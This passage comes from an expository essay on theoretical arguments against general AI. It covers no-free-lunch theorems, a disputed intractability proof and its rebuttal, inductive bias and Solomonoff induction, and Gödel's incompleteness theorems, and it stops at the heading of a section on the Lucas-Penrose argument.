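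A specialist may win by only a small margin. The fixed 0.73 forecast is as specialised as a method can be, yet after 1,000 flips with 730 heads, its score is only about 28 times that of Laplace's rule. That advantage is small compared with the factor of 10⁴⁶ by which Laplace's rule beats 50-50 guessing on the same flips. A generalist can also outperform a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can improve performance when the tasks share some structure.

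The better evidence for specialisation is empirical and does not depend on the no-free-lunch theorems. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made large gains with a design and training process built for that one task. Researchers have also found "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes a network worse at another because the two compete for its capacity.

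Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a combined system might match the protein specialist if it specialises internally, for example by sending each query to a dedicated part of the network. Such a system could fold both proteins and laundry, and its users would have little reason to care how it divided the work. Given this exception, the argument is about how to build a system with many abilities, and it gives no reason to think that building one is impossible.

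### A proof about learning human behaviour

The no-free-lunch theorems leave out running time, which is central to a different kind of proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) announce a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable in this sense if no algorithm can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

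Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train an AI on examples of what people do in various situations. To make the result as strong as possible, they assume favorable conditions for the engineer. The data contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, which means that a suitable program exists.

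They set a low standard of success, too. Each situation s is a string of n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If there are twelve possible behaviours and three of them are human-like in each situation, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia needs to do only slightly better. The learning method may also fail on most attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no tractable method can meet this standard.

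They do so by showing that a fast method would also solve another problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Here someone receives samples of n-bit strings, each with a yes-or-no label, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short and efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. With a fast learning method in hand, this would be easy:

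1. Run the method on the samples several times, so that it produces several programs.
2. Test each program on fresh samples and keep the best one.
3. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it does not.

But Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) had proved that distinguishing these two cases is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, as a completed sudoku is. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

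The proof therefore depends on the assumption that no such algorithms exist. Because Hirahara's argument and the procedure above both involve random choices, the assumption has to cover algorithms that make random choices and are right with high probability. Formally, it states that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that such algorithms can solve quickly. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, lists this and the related P ≠ NP as widely believed but unproven. Most theorists would accept this assumption, and the main objection to the argument by van Rooij and colleagues does not concern it.

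Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had made that objection earlier in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He observes that the source of the data changes partway through the argument. Dr. Ingenia's samples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but in the proof the learning method receives samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which are unrelated to human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour well and failed at everything else would be useless for Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not lead to a contradiction. The proof works only if the method must succeed on any data that a fast program could generate. It then shows that every fast learning method fails on some data source, much as the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner does badly on some task.

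Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by applying the proof to other tasks. If we replace human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of images, every step stays the same, and the proof would imply that learning to classify those images is intractable. Neural networks had been doing it successfully since 2012. The substitution also works for telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the halfway mark, which is easy to learn.

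The low standard of success is a sign that the theorem is about something other than human behaviour. Suppose that, in the example with twelve behaviours, saying nothing is human-like in half of all situations. A program that always says nothing then succeeds 50% of the time, twice the rate of random guessing, without having learned anything. This strategy fails only when every behaviour is appropriate about equally often. The data sources that make the problem hard must therefore be roughly uniform in this way, and human behaviour is far from uniform.

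A remark by Hirahara casts further doubt on the link to real engineering. In the "perfect" case of the theorem, the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in a fixed selection of the input's bits are 1. Each sample gives one equation about which bits belong to the selection, so anyone with enough samples can find a rule that fits by solving simultaneous equations. Hirahara notes that this is easy, and that the hard part is deciding whether a short program can express such a rule. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the limit on the program's length. In Dr. Ingenia's problem this limit is K, which represents the available computer memory, and van Rooij and colleagues mention that the engineer can buy more memory.

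A defender of the proof could argue that human behaviour is close to arbitrary after all. Van Rooij and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable, so examples of human behaviour could include the output of almost any algorithm. Guerzhoy considers this defence, which would cover cases such as someone encrypting messages by hand with a secret key. No learner could predict the result without the key, but he does not think that predicting it is a natural or interesting task for an AI. Learning may also become much easier if the data include people's intermediate steps, or computer code for the algorithms they follow. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that the parts no machine can learn are parts that matter.

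Van Rooij and colleagues also anticipate the reply that existing AI systems already seem human-like. They attribute this impression to weak tests and predict that rigorous tests will always reveal differences from humans. Experiments would have to show whether that is true of a given system. If every apparent success is taken as proof that the test was too easy, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the prediction.

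They do not seem to have answered Guerzhoy's objection in print, though *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published their article, also published a version of his reply in 2026. In a list of traps for researchers to avoid, Van Rooij and Guest still maintain that AI systems are decoys and cannot scale.

Guerzhoy points out another problem for the argument, which is that a physical process on Earth has already produced organisms with human-level language. Anyone who thinks no physical process could do this tractably must suppose that either NP problems are easy after all or something astronomically unlikely happened here. Van Rooij and colleagues could respond that evolution had billions of years and did not work by copying samples of behaviour. But children learn human behaviour from examples within a few years, using brains that evolution has prepared for this. Since Dr. Ingenia can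 use any method, the theorem would have to rule out methods that start with a similar advantage.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues set out to attack the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, and he agrees that nobody has proved it. Neural networks learned to classify photographs partly because one design, the convolutional network, happens to suit natural images. Whether some design suits human behaviour as a whole depends on what human behaviour is like, so a theorem about arbitrary data cannot settle the question.

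## Inductive bias: what the no-free-lunch theorems still require

Convolutional networks suit photographs partly because their design favours local patterns that can appear anywhere in an image. That preference is an inductive bias, meaning anything that leads a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. The no-free-lunch theorems support the conclusion that a learner working from data alone needs an inductive bias, and that the first one cannot come from data. This is weaker than the claim that general intelligence is impossible, which the theorems don't establish.

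### Three observations of an unknown function

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the need for a bias with a function f that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Someone observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and wants to know f(0).

The observations leave the answer completely open. Each of the other 16 inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the data. Each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly one in 19 of them.

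Most people would guess 0, from the rule f(x) = x. But another rule fits equally well:

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where we divide the result by 19 and keep the remainder. The product is zero when x is 4, 8 or 11, so g returns the observed values. At 0 the formula gives −352, which leaves a remainder of 9.

A learner that chooses from a small set of rules is less likely to overfit, which means doing much better on its training data than on new data. But the size of a set doesn't show whether it contains the right rule, so this result doesn't support the natural objection that g is contrived. The rule f(x) = x belongs to the set of straight lines, ax + b, and g belongs to the set of rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Both sets have 19² = 361 members, and exactly one rule in each fits the three observations.

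Preferring low powers of x would settle this case in favour of f(x) = x, but it works poorly in general. For example, a rule that returns 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others is easy to state, but no straight line fits it well.

### Learning a bias from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same obstacle arises if we say experience has taught us to expect simple rules. Suppose a learner has seen the complete function in each of several past problems and wants to predict the function in the next one. Suppose also that every possible function has a number. The learner's history is then itself a partly observed function, which maps each problem's position in the series to the number of that problem's function. Predicting the next problem's function means predicting an unobserved value of this larger function, so by the same counting argument, the history is equally compatible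 with every possible next function.

Evolution faces this obstacle too. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes one fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Every day the creatures all receive the same number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained all functions in equal proportions, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives a new number on the fourth day, the same fraction as on the first.

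A slight bias at the start would make a large difference. Suppose one creature in a thousand computes f(x) = x, and the rest are spread evenly over all functions. Only one in 6,859 of the rest survives the first three days, so about 87% of the survivors compute f(x) = x, and about 88% of all survivors get through the fourth day. If the extra one in a thousand had computed g instead, just as many would have survived the first three days, so those days can't show which bias is helpful. But every creature computing g would then have died on the fourth day, and fewer than 1% of those still alive after three days would have survived it.

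Ebtekar and colleagues add that no realistic population would start out uniform. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute would appear more often than others. On this account, life began with an unlearned bias towards simplicity.

### How broad one bias can be

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a single bias towards simplicity suits a very wide range of problems. Many researchers instead read the no-free-lunch theorems as showing that each kind of problem needs a learner designed for it.

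Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple a string is by the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. A very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s. A program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the list itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems is therefore almost entirely over data with no pattern to find.

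Real data, unlike random data, have structure that makes them easier to compress. A standard compression program reduced a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the code needed to unpack it. After Goldblum and colleagues shuffled the data at random, they could only reduce it to 837 megabytes.

Learning depends more on the labels, so Goldblum and colleagues also compressed those. If a trained network predicts labels well, one can store the network and a short list of corrections instead of the labels. They counted the network, the corrections and about 2.5 kilobytes of code. For two standard image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the total took up much less space than the labels alone would. Random labels can almost never be compressed this way, and from that fact they derive their own no-free-lunch theorem: given enough randomly labelled examples,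 no classifier of limited size can fit even the training data noticeably better than chance.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested a convolutional network on data it was not designed for. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature, and trained the network to classify the images. The network performed well, even though neighbouring pixels had no special connection and a preference for local visual patterns was therefore no use. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained network can be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy. Convolutional networks evidently have a broad bias towards simplicity as well as a narrow bias towards the patterns found in photographs.

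Language models also assign higher probabilities to simpler sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated many sequences from formulas such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in the largest version of the model than in the small ones.

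To find out whether this preference comes from training, they used trained and untrained versions of GPT-2 to generate 100,000 sequences of 100 binary digits. Here the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2 (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, base | 60.81 |
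| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues emphasise that even the untrained models differ from coin tosses. With so many samples the difference is certainly real, but it is less than half a digit. Nearly all of the preference in this test came from training on human text, which suggests that a language model acquires much of its bias during training. This is consistent with the result about earlier problems, since the untrained network must already have had some bias to learn from the text.

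They also challenge the belief that people must choose different models for small and large datasets. GoogLeNet, a small image network, scored 93.8% on the small CIFAR-10 dataset but only 69.8% on the much larger ImageNet. A larger network, ViT-B/16, scored 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on ImageNet. A combination of the two, with a penalty for relying on the larger one, scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, however, the combination scored 72.0%, below GoogLeNet's 75.2%.

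All these models are old; GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-3 from 2020. The later work that Ebtekar and colleagues survey mostly supports the same conclusion but does not settle it. In 2024 Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a wide network with randomly set parameters is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could compute. Narrow networks are similar to short programs but not the same, and Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

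### Why a structured world is not enough

Wolpert has a reply to anyone who dismisses the theorems because the real world is not uniformly random: this fact alone establishes nothing about which algorithm to use. An algorithm's expected performance is

Σ P(f) × (score on f),

where the sum runs over every possible function f, and P(f) is the probability that f is the one the algorithm faces. An algorithm does well if its high scores fall on the functions that are likely to come up, and a non-uniform P could favour any algorithm.

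In the oatmeal example, repeating yesterday's result worked well when the cook made the same oatmeal every day. If the cook instead alternates, only TNT and NTN can occur; suppose they are equally likely. This distribution is just as far from uniform, but the predictor that repeats yesterday's result makes five mistakes in six guesses, while the one that reverses it makes one.

Wolpert applies the same reasoning to cross-validation. Anyone who prefers it to its opposite is assuming something about how the candidates relate to the world, and Wolpert says that nobody has ever stated this assumption mathematically. He observes that almost every other assumption in machine learning has its critics, but nobody disputes the value of testing on held-out data, which resembles the scientific method itself.

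This is a good reply to someone who says only that the world has structure. But Goldblum and colleagues identify a kind of structure that many datasets share and show that neural networks favour it. They cannot prove that future datasets will share it too, and they acknowledge that facts about real-world data cannot be proved mathematically. But an engineer building a bridge cannot prove that steel will be as strong tomorrow as it is today either, so the lack of a proof counts no more against general AI than against bridges.

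The degree of structure also affects how much data a learner needs. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, adapted a no-free-lunch theorem to non-uniform data. They found that the number of examples needed for successful learning grows with the exponential of the data's Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible examples. Learning therefore takes fewer examples when a few kinds dominate, but the requirement does not disappear.

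### Algorithms that take a model as input

In his original 1996 paper, Wolpert argued that people who use a learning algorithm have no formal justification for it unless they can show that the world suits the algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert never justified his own starting point, the uniform distribution, or even the idea that some objective probability governs which learning problems arise.

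They also think the demand rests on a mistake about induction, the practice of drawing general conclusions from particular observations. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that all induction assumes that nature is uniform, and that nobody can justify this without arguing in a circle. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that every induction needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. A doctor reading a scan and a bank checking for fraud can each rely on assumptions about their own subject.

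Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms work this way. They take as input the data and a "model", which here means a set of candidate rules that the user considers promising. The best-known method of this kind, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the rule in the set that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. In the example with 19 values, it returns f(x) = x if the user supplies the straight lines, and g if the user supplies the other set of 361 rules. If g turns out to be wrong, the error comes from the set the user supplied, not from the method.

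The method also comes with a guarantee. If the user supplies a set F of candidate rules and n training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the future cases, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

√(ln |F| / 2n),

where |F| is the number of rules in the set. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which chooses the rule with the most mistakes, comes equally close to the worst rule in the set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that it would be absurd to call the two methods equally justified, and they make the same case for cross-validation.

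The guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. If coin tosses determined the labels of a huge number of possible inputs, nearly every rule in a set of modest size would be wrong about half the time. The best and worst rules would then be almost equally bad, so coming close to the best would be useless.

Wolpert also objects that such guarantees hold the true rule fixed and average over the training data that someone might have received, whereas in practice the learner knows the data and doesn't know the rule. Turning the guarantee into a statement about unseen cases, given the data in hand, requires an assumption about which rules are probable. This objection is part of a long-running dispute between Bayesian and other statisticians. A user with good reason to think that the set contains an accurate rule can accept Wolpert's point and still prefer the method to its opposite,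 since that reason is itself an assumption about the world.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have answered Hume. The user still has to justify the choice of candidate rules, usually by appeal to earlier inductions, which rely on assumptions of their own. They also admit that their distinction is harder to draw in deep learning, where the method is hard to separate from the model. A statistician can choose a different set of rules for each task, but a general AI system would have to make such choices itself, so its designers need a starting bias that suits a great many tasks.

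### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction, the most general method on Yudkowsky's ladder of predictors, has an extremely broad bias. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe it as follows. Take a computer that can run any program, and give it a random one by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

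M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, leaving out those that only add unneeded bits to the end of another. After seeing x, the method predicts that the next digit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs count for most, but every program counts for something.

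This bias guarantees a limit on bad predictions when a program generates the data. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. However much of the sequence we have seen, this program alone contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to M, so M can never fall below that. But M falls by at least half whenever the method gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less. Since M starts at no more than 1, this can happen at most 1,000 times in the whole sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter give a related result for sequences with a random element. If some program can compute the true probabilities, the method's predictions converge to them.

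The no-free-lunch theorems still hold, because the guarantee is useless for patternless data. The shortest program that outputs a million coin tosses is about a million bits long, so the method could predict every toss incorrectly without violating its guarantee.

No computer can carry out the method, because calculating M would require knowing which programs will ever produce the string x, and some programs run forever without making this clear. A computer can approach M from below by running more and more programs for longer, but it can never tell how close it is. A cleverer algorithm would not avoid the problem, because any program that always makes a prediction gets every item of some computable sequence wrong, as the argument against Hassabis's claim showed. No such program can therefore eventually succeed on all computable sequences. Rathmanner and Hutter see Solomonoff induction as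 a gold standard for practical methods to approximate, much as chess programs approximate perfect play.

The other difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. If a language had a one-letter command for g, g would be simpler than f(x) = x. Translating programs from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed length, that of an interpreter, so the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. For a short sequence, though, someone could choose a language that makes the method predict any continuation they like. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest reducing this freedom by putting background knowledge, perhaps even all of science, in front of the data.

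Ebtekar and colleagues develop this idea by giving up on a neutral measure of simplicity. They count a method as accessible if a short program can produce it using everything the learner already has, which they call its "information vantage point". Someone who owns a copy of *Hamlet* can specify the text by its title, while someone without a copy needs a far longer description. They prove that, apart from a fixed constant, a rival method can outpredict Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point only to the extent that the rival's code contains extra information about the data. A program that already contained next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody can write that program now.

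Wolpert criticised earlier work in this tradition for merely assuming a prior in favour of short programs and then finding that some algorithms do better under that prior. The newer result is less open to this criticism because it holds for any data and does not assume that the world is simple. The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues say that the method may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better.

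### What follows for general AI

A system can be general only over some range of tasks, but the no-free-lunch theorems allow that range to include everything people want done. LeCun counts the tasks outside it as evidence against human generality. Most of those tasks have no pattern for any learner to find, so a system biased towards short programs would lose little by doing badly on them.

Limited computing power is a more serious restriction. Guerzhoy's example of encryption with a secret key applies here too, because an encrypted message can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still look random to any practical learner without the key. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input and so cannot carry out many simple algorithms. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, models that write out their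 reasoning step by step come closer to general-purpose computation. Finding out how wide a range of tasks such a system can handle requires experiments, particularly on tasks unlike those in its training.

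## What Gödel's incompleteness theorems state

Gödel's theorems are about mathematical proof and do not address learning. In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to put all of mathematics into a formal system and prove, by elementary means, that the system would never produce a contradiction. He also assumed that the standard axioms of arithmetic settle every question about whole numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel, a 24-year-old logician in Vienna, published two theorems that refuted this assumption and made Hilbert's plan unworkable in its original form. Gödel had set out to contribute to the plan, according to Zach's *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme I’*.

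### The first theorem

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. The first incompleteness theorem applies to any system F that meets three conditions:

1. An algorithm can recognise F's axioms and check its proofs, as the definition of a formal system requires.
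2. F is consistent.
3. F contains a certain amount of arithmetic.

For every such system F, there is a sentence about whole numbers that F can neither prove nor refute, where refuting it means proving its negation.

The third condition requires very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it is enough to have Robinson arithmetic, a system with seven axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic, the standard system, also has the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Set theory meets the condition too, because whole numbers can be defined as sets.

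The conclusion can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. An inconsistent system is complete but useless, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. A system that takes every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom is consistent and complete, but no algorithm could recognise its axioms. Some systems with less arithmetic are also complete.

Adding the undecidable sentence to F as a new axiom does not make the system complete. If the enlarged system is consistent, it also meets all three conditions, so there is another sentence it can neither prove nor disprove.

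### Building the Gödel sentence

Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He first gave each symbol a number. The symbol for zero, 0, has the number 1, and the symbol f, for "the successor of", has the number 3. A string of symbols with the numbers a, b, c and so on then has the code

2^a × 3^b × 5^c × …,

which uses the prime numbers in order. The number one, written f0, has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and the number two, written ff0, has the code 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1,080. A whole number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the string from its code. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a code as well.

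Checking a proof is mechanical, so a calculation can determine whether the number x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y. Gödel built up this relation from simpler ones in a series of 45 definitions. Even Robinson arithmetic can prove the result of any such calculation. If x is the code of such a proof, F proves that it is, and if not, F proves that it is not.

A formula is then "provable" if some number is the code of a proof of it. If a formula is provable, F can prove this by checking that code. If it is not provable, F may be unable to prove that, since checking the numbers one by one would never end.

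The next step produces a sentence about its own code. Suppose, for illustration, that the formula "x is even" has the code 50. Putting 50 in place of x gives the sentence "50 is even". Now consider this formula:

F has no proof of the sentence that results from putting x in place of the variable in the formula with code x.

Arithmetic can express it, because replacing a variable by a number is a mechanical operation on codes. The formula therefore has a code of its own, q. Putting q in place of x gives a sentence, G:

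F has no proof of the sentence that results from putting q in place of the variable in the formula with code q.

The resulting sentence is G itself, so G is true if and only if F has no proof of G. F can prove this equivalence. G is called the Gödel sentence of F.

People often paraphrase G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking this too literally, since the equivalence between G and the statement that G is unprovable guarantees only that both are true or both are false, not that they mean the same thing. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, notes that one can also write G as the claim that a particular polynomial equation has no whole-number solutions.

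It is now possible to work out what would happen if F proved G:

1. Some number would be the code of the proof. F could check this, so F would prove that G is provable.
2. F proves that G holds only if G is not provable. From G, F would therefore also prove that G is not provable.
3. These two results contradict each other. If F is consistent, it does not prove G.

Suppose instead that F refuted G. F would then prove that some number is the code of a proof of G. But if F is consistent, there is no such proof, and F can also prove of each particular number that it is not the code of one. This is not a contradiction within F, because a proof has finitely many steps and cannot combine infinitely many separate results.

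Gödel excluded this case by also assuming ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency. For example, if F is consistent, adding the negation of G to it produces another consistent system, because F does not prove G. Yet the new system proves the false statement that G has a proof in F. A consistent system can therefore be unsound, meaning that it proves a false statement.

Rosser (1936), in *Extensions of some theorems of Gödel and Church*, showed that consistency alone is enough. His proof uses a different sentence, R, which is equivalent to the claim that for every proof of R in F, there is a proof of R's negation with a smaller code.

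- If F proved R, with a proof whose code is n, F could check the numbers below n and verify that none is the code of a proof of R's negation. F would then refute R.
- If F refuted R, with a proof whose code is n, F could verify that no number up to n is the code of a proof of R. Any proof of R would then have a code larger than n, so F would prove R.

In both cases F would be inconsistent. The checks involve only finitely many numbers, so the gap between "each number" and "all numbers" does not arise.

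### What we know about the Gödel sentence

A Gödel sentence is often called "true but unprovable". G is true if F has no proof of it, and a consistent F has none. But the proof establishes only a conditional:

If F is consistent, then G is true.

A system's Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent. Suppose someone adds the axiom 0 = 1 to Peano arithmetic. Gödel's construction still produces a Gödel sentence for the new system, but the system is inconsistent and therefore proves every sentence, including this one. A Gödel sentence is true only if its system can't prove it, so this one is false. Carrying out the construction doesn't reveal this, and a person who declared every system's Gödel sentence true would sometimes be wrong.

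F can prove the conditional too. The three steps above use only facts about codes and proofs, and a system with slightly more arithmetic than Robinson's can carry them out. Let Con(F) be the arithmetical sentence that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in F. Then F proves

Con(F) → G.

F can also prove everything that Gödel's proof shows about G. To conclude that G is true, a person needs a separate reason to believe that F is consistent.

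### The second theorem

The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system F of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, Con(F). If F can prove the conditional Con(F) → G, then a proof of Con(F) in F would also give a proof of G, which a consistent F does not prove. The main task is therefore to show that F can prove the conditional, as Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel’s theorems*.

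The second theorem requires a little more of the formal system F than the first does. For the standard proofs, F needs roughly the strength of primitive recursive arithmetic, which adds a limited form of induction to Robinson's axioms. The formula that expresses "provable" must also behave as provability ordinarily does. For example, F must prove that if A and "if A then B" are provable, then so is B.

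Rosser's method shows why the choice of formula matters. It counts a sentence as provable only if the sentence has a proof and its negation has no proof with a smaller code. In a consistent system, this definition picks out the same sentences as the usual one. But F can now prove that 0 = 1 is not provable. F has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, it can check that no smaller number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, and the definition rules out any proof with a larger code. This is weaker than proving Con(F), because even in an inconsistent system, 0 = 1 is unprovable in the new sense if the system's first proof of 0 ≠ 1 has a smaller code than its first proof of 0 = 1.

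The second theorem does not prevent anyone from proving F's consistency by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that goes beyond it. A simpler argument is that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the whole numbers and its rules lead from truths only to other truths, so it can never prove 0 = 1. In a mailing list post, *Godel Sentence* (2003), the Swedish logician Torkel Franzén called the consistency of Peano arithmetic a "trivial result" and combined it with Gödel's theorem to obtain a true sentence that Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

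Not every system has such an easy argument for its consistency. Franzén's 2005 book on uses and abuses of the theorem, quoted in the blog post *more gödel*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) added as an axiom. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, which Peano arithmetic can verify by calculation, so the system is inconsistent. Seeing that this system is consistent is therefore as hard as seeing that Goldbach's conjecture is true, and Franzén knew of no general method for doing so.

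Experts can also be wrong about their own systems. In 1932 the American logician Alonzo Church suggested in a letter to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had devised. Rosser and Stephen Kleene later proved that the system was inconsistent.

Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that people can see the truth of Gödel sentences that machines cannot prove. Their argument therefore depends on people being able to know that the relevant systems are consistent.

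### Theories that are complete

The theorems do not apply to some substantial parts of mathematics. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete. Its language can express, for example, that every number is even or odd (for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1). It cannot define prime numbers or express the relation between a proof and its code, which Gödel's construction requires.

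Because the theory is complete, an algorithm can decide any sentence in its language. The algorithm lists proofs one by one until it finds one for the sentence or its negation. Completeness guarantees that the search will end, though it may take impractically long.

Multiplication without addition also gives a complete theory, as Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930. Whole-number arithmetic becomes incomplete when a system has both.

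Alfred Tarski showed that the first-order theory of the real numbers, which include fractions and numbers such as √2, is complete even with both addition and multiplication. "First-order" means that phrases such as "for every" and "there is" range over individual numbers and not over sets of numbers. Tarski's monograph, *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*, gives an algorithm that determines whether any given sentence of the theory is true. The first-order theory of Euclidean geometry is also complete.

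Tarski's theory of the real numbers is easier than whole-number arithmetic, even though the real numbers include the whole numbers, because no formula in Tarski's language picks out the whole numbers from the rest. For example, the equation x² + y² = 3 has infinitely many real solutions but no whole-number solutions. The theory can express the question about real solutions, but it has no general way to ask whether an equation has whole-number solutions, and Gödel's coding requires questions of that sort. Given enough time and memory, a machine could correctly answer every question that can be expressed in Tarski's theory.

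### Unprovable in one system, provable in another

Gödel's theorem shows that for each system it covers, there is a sentence that the system cannot settle. The sentence depends on the system, so the theorem does not identify any truth that is unprovable in every system. Inferring that there is a sentence no system can settle would be like inferring, from the fact that no shoe fits everybody, that somebody has feet no shoe fits. If a system F cannot prove a sentence G, adding G to F as an axiom gives a new system that proves G in one line.

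That one-line proof gives nobody a reason to believe G, but in some cases a stronger system contains a real proof. Reuben Goodstein's theorem of 1944 is an example. It concerns sequences that start with a whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2 with any exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 by a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is then written in powers of 3, and replacing every 3 by a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach zero has more than 120 million digits. Goodstein proved that the sequence reaches zero from every starting number.

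In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. It can prove that the Goodstein sequence from any particular starting number reaches zero, but not that this happens for every starting number. Mathematicians nevertheless accept Goodstein's proof, which uses set-theoretic methods that go beyond Peano arithmetic.

Moving to a stronger system becomes harder to justify as the systems get stronger. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, known as ZFC, is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. If it is consistent, there are truths about whole numbers that it cannot prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that proving them would take methods that go beyond ZFC and that mathematicians today would not regard as unproblematic and conclusive. The theorem does not settle whether people could come to accept stronger axioms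 for good reasons, or how far they could continue doing so.

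## The Lucas-Penrose argument that minds are not machines

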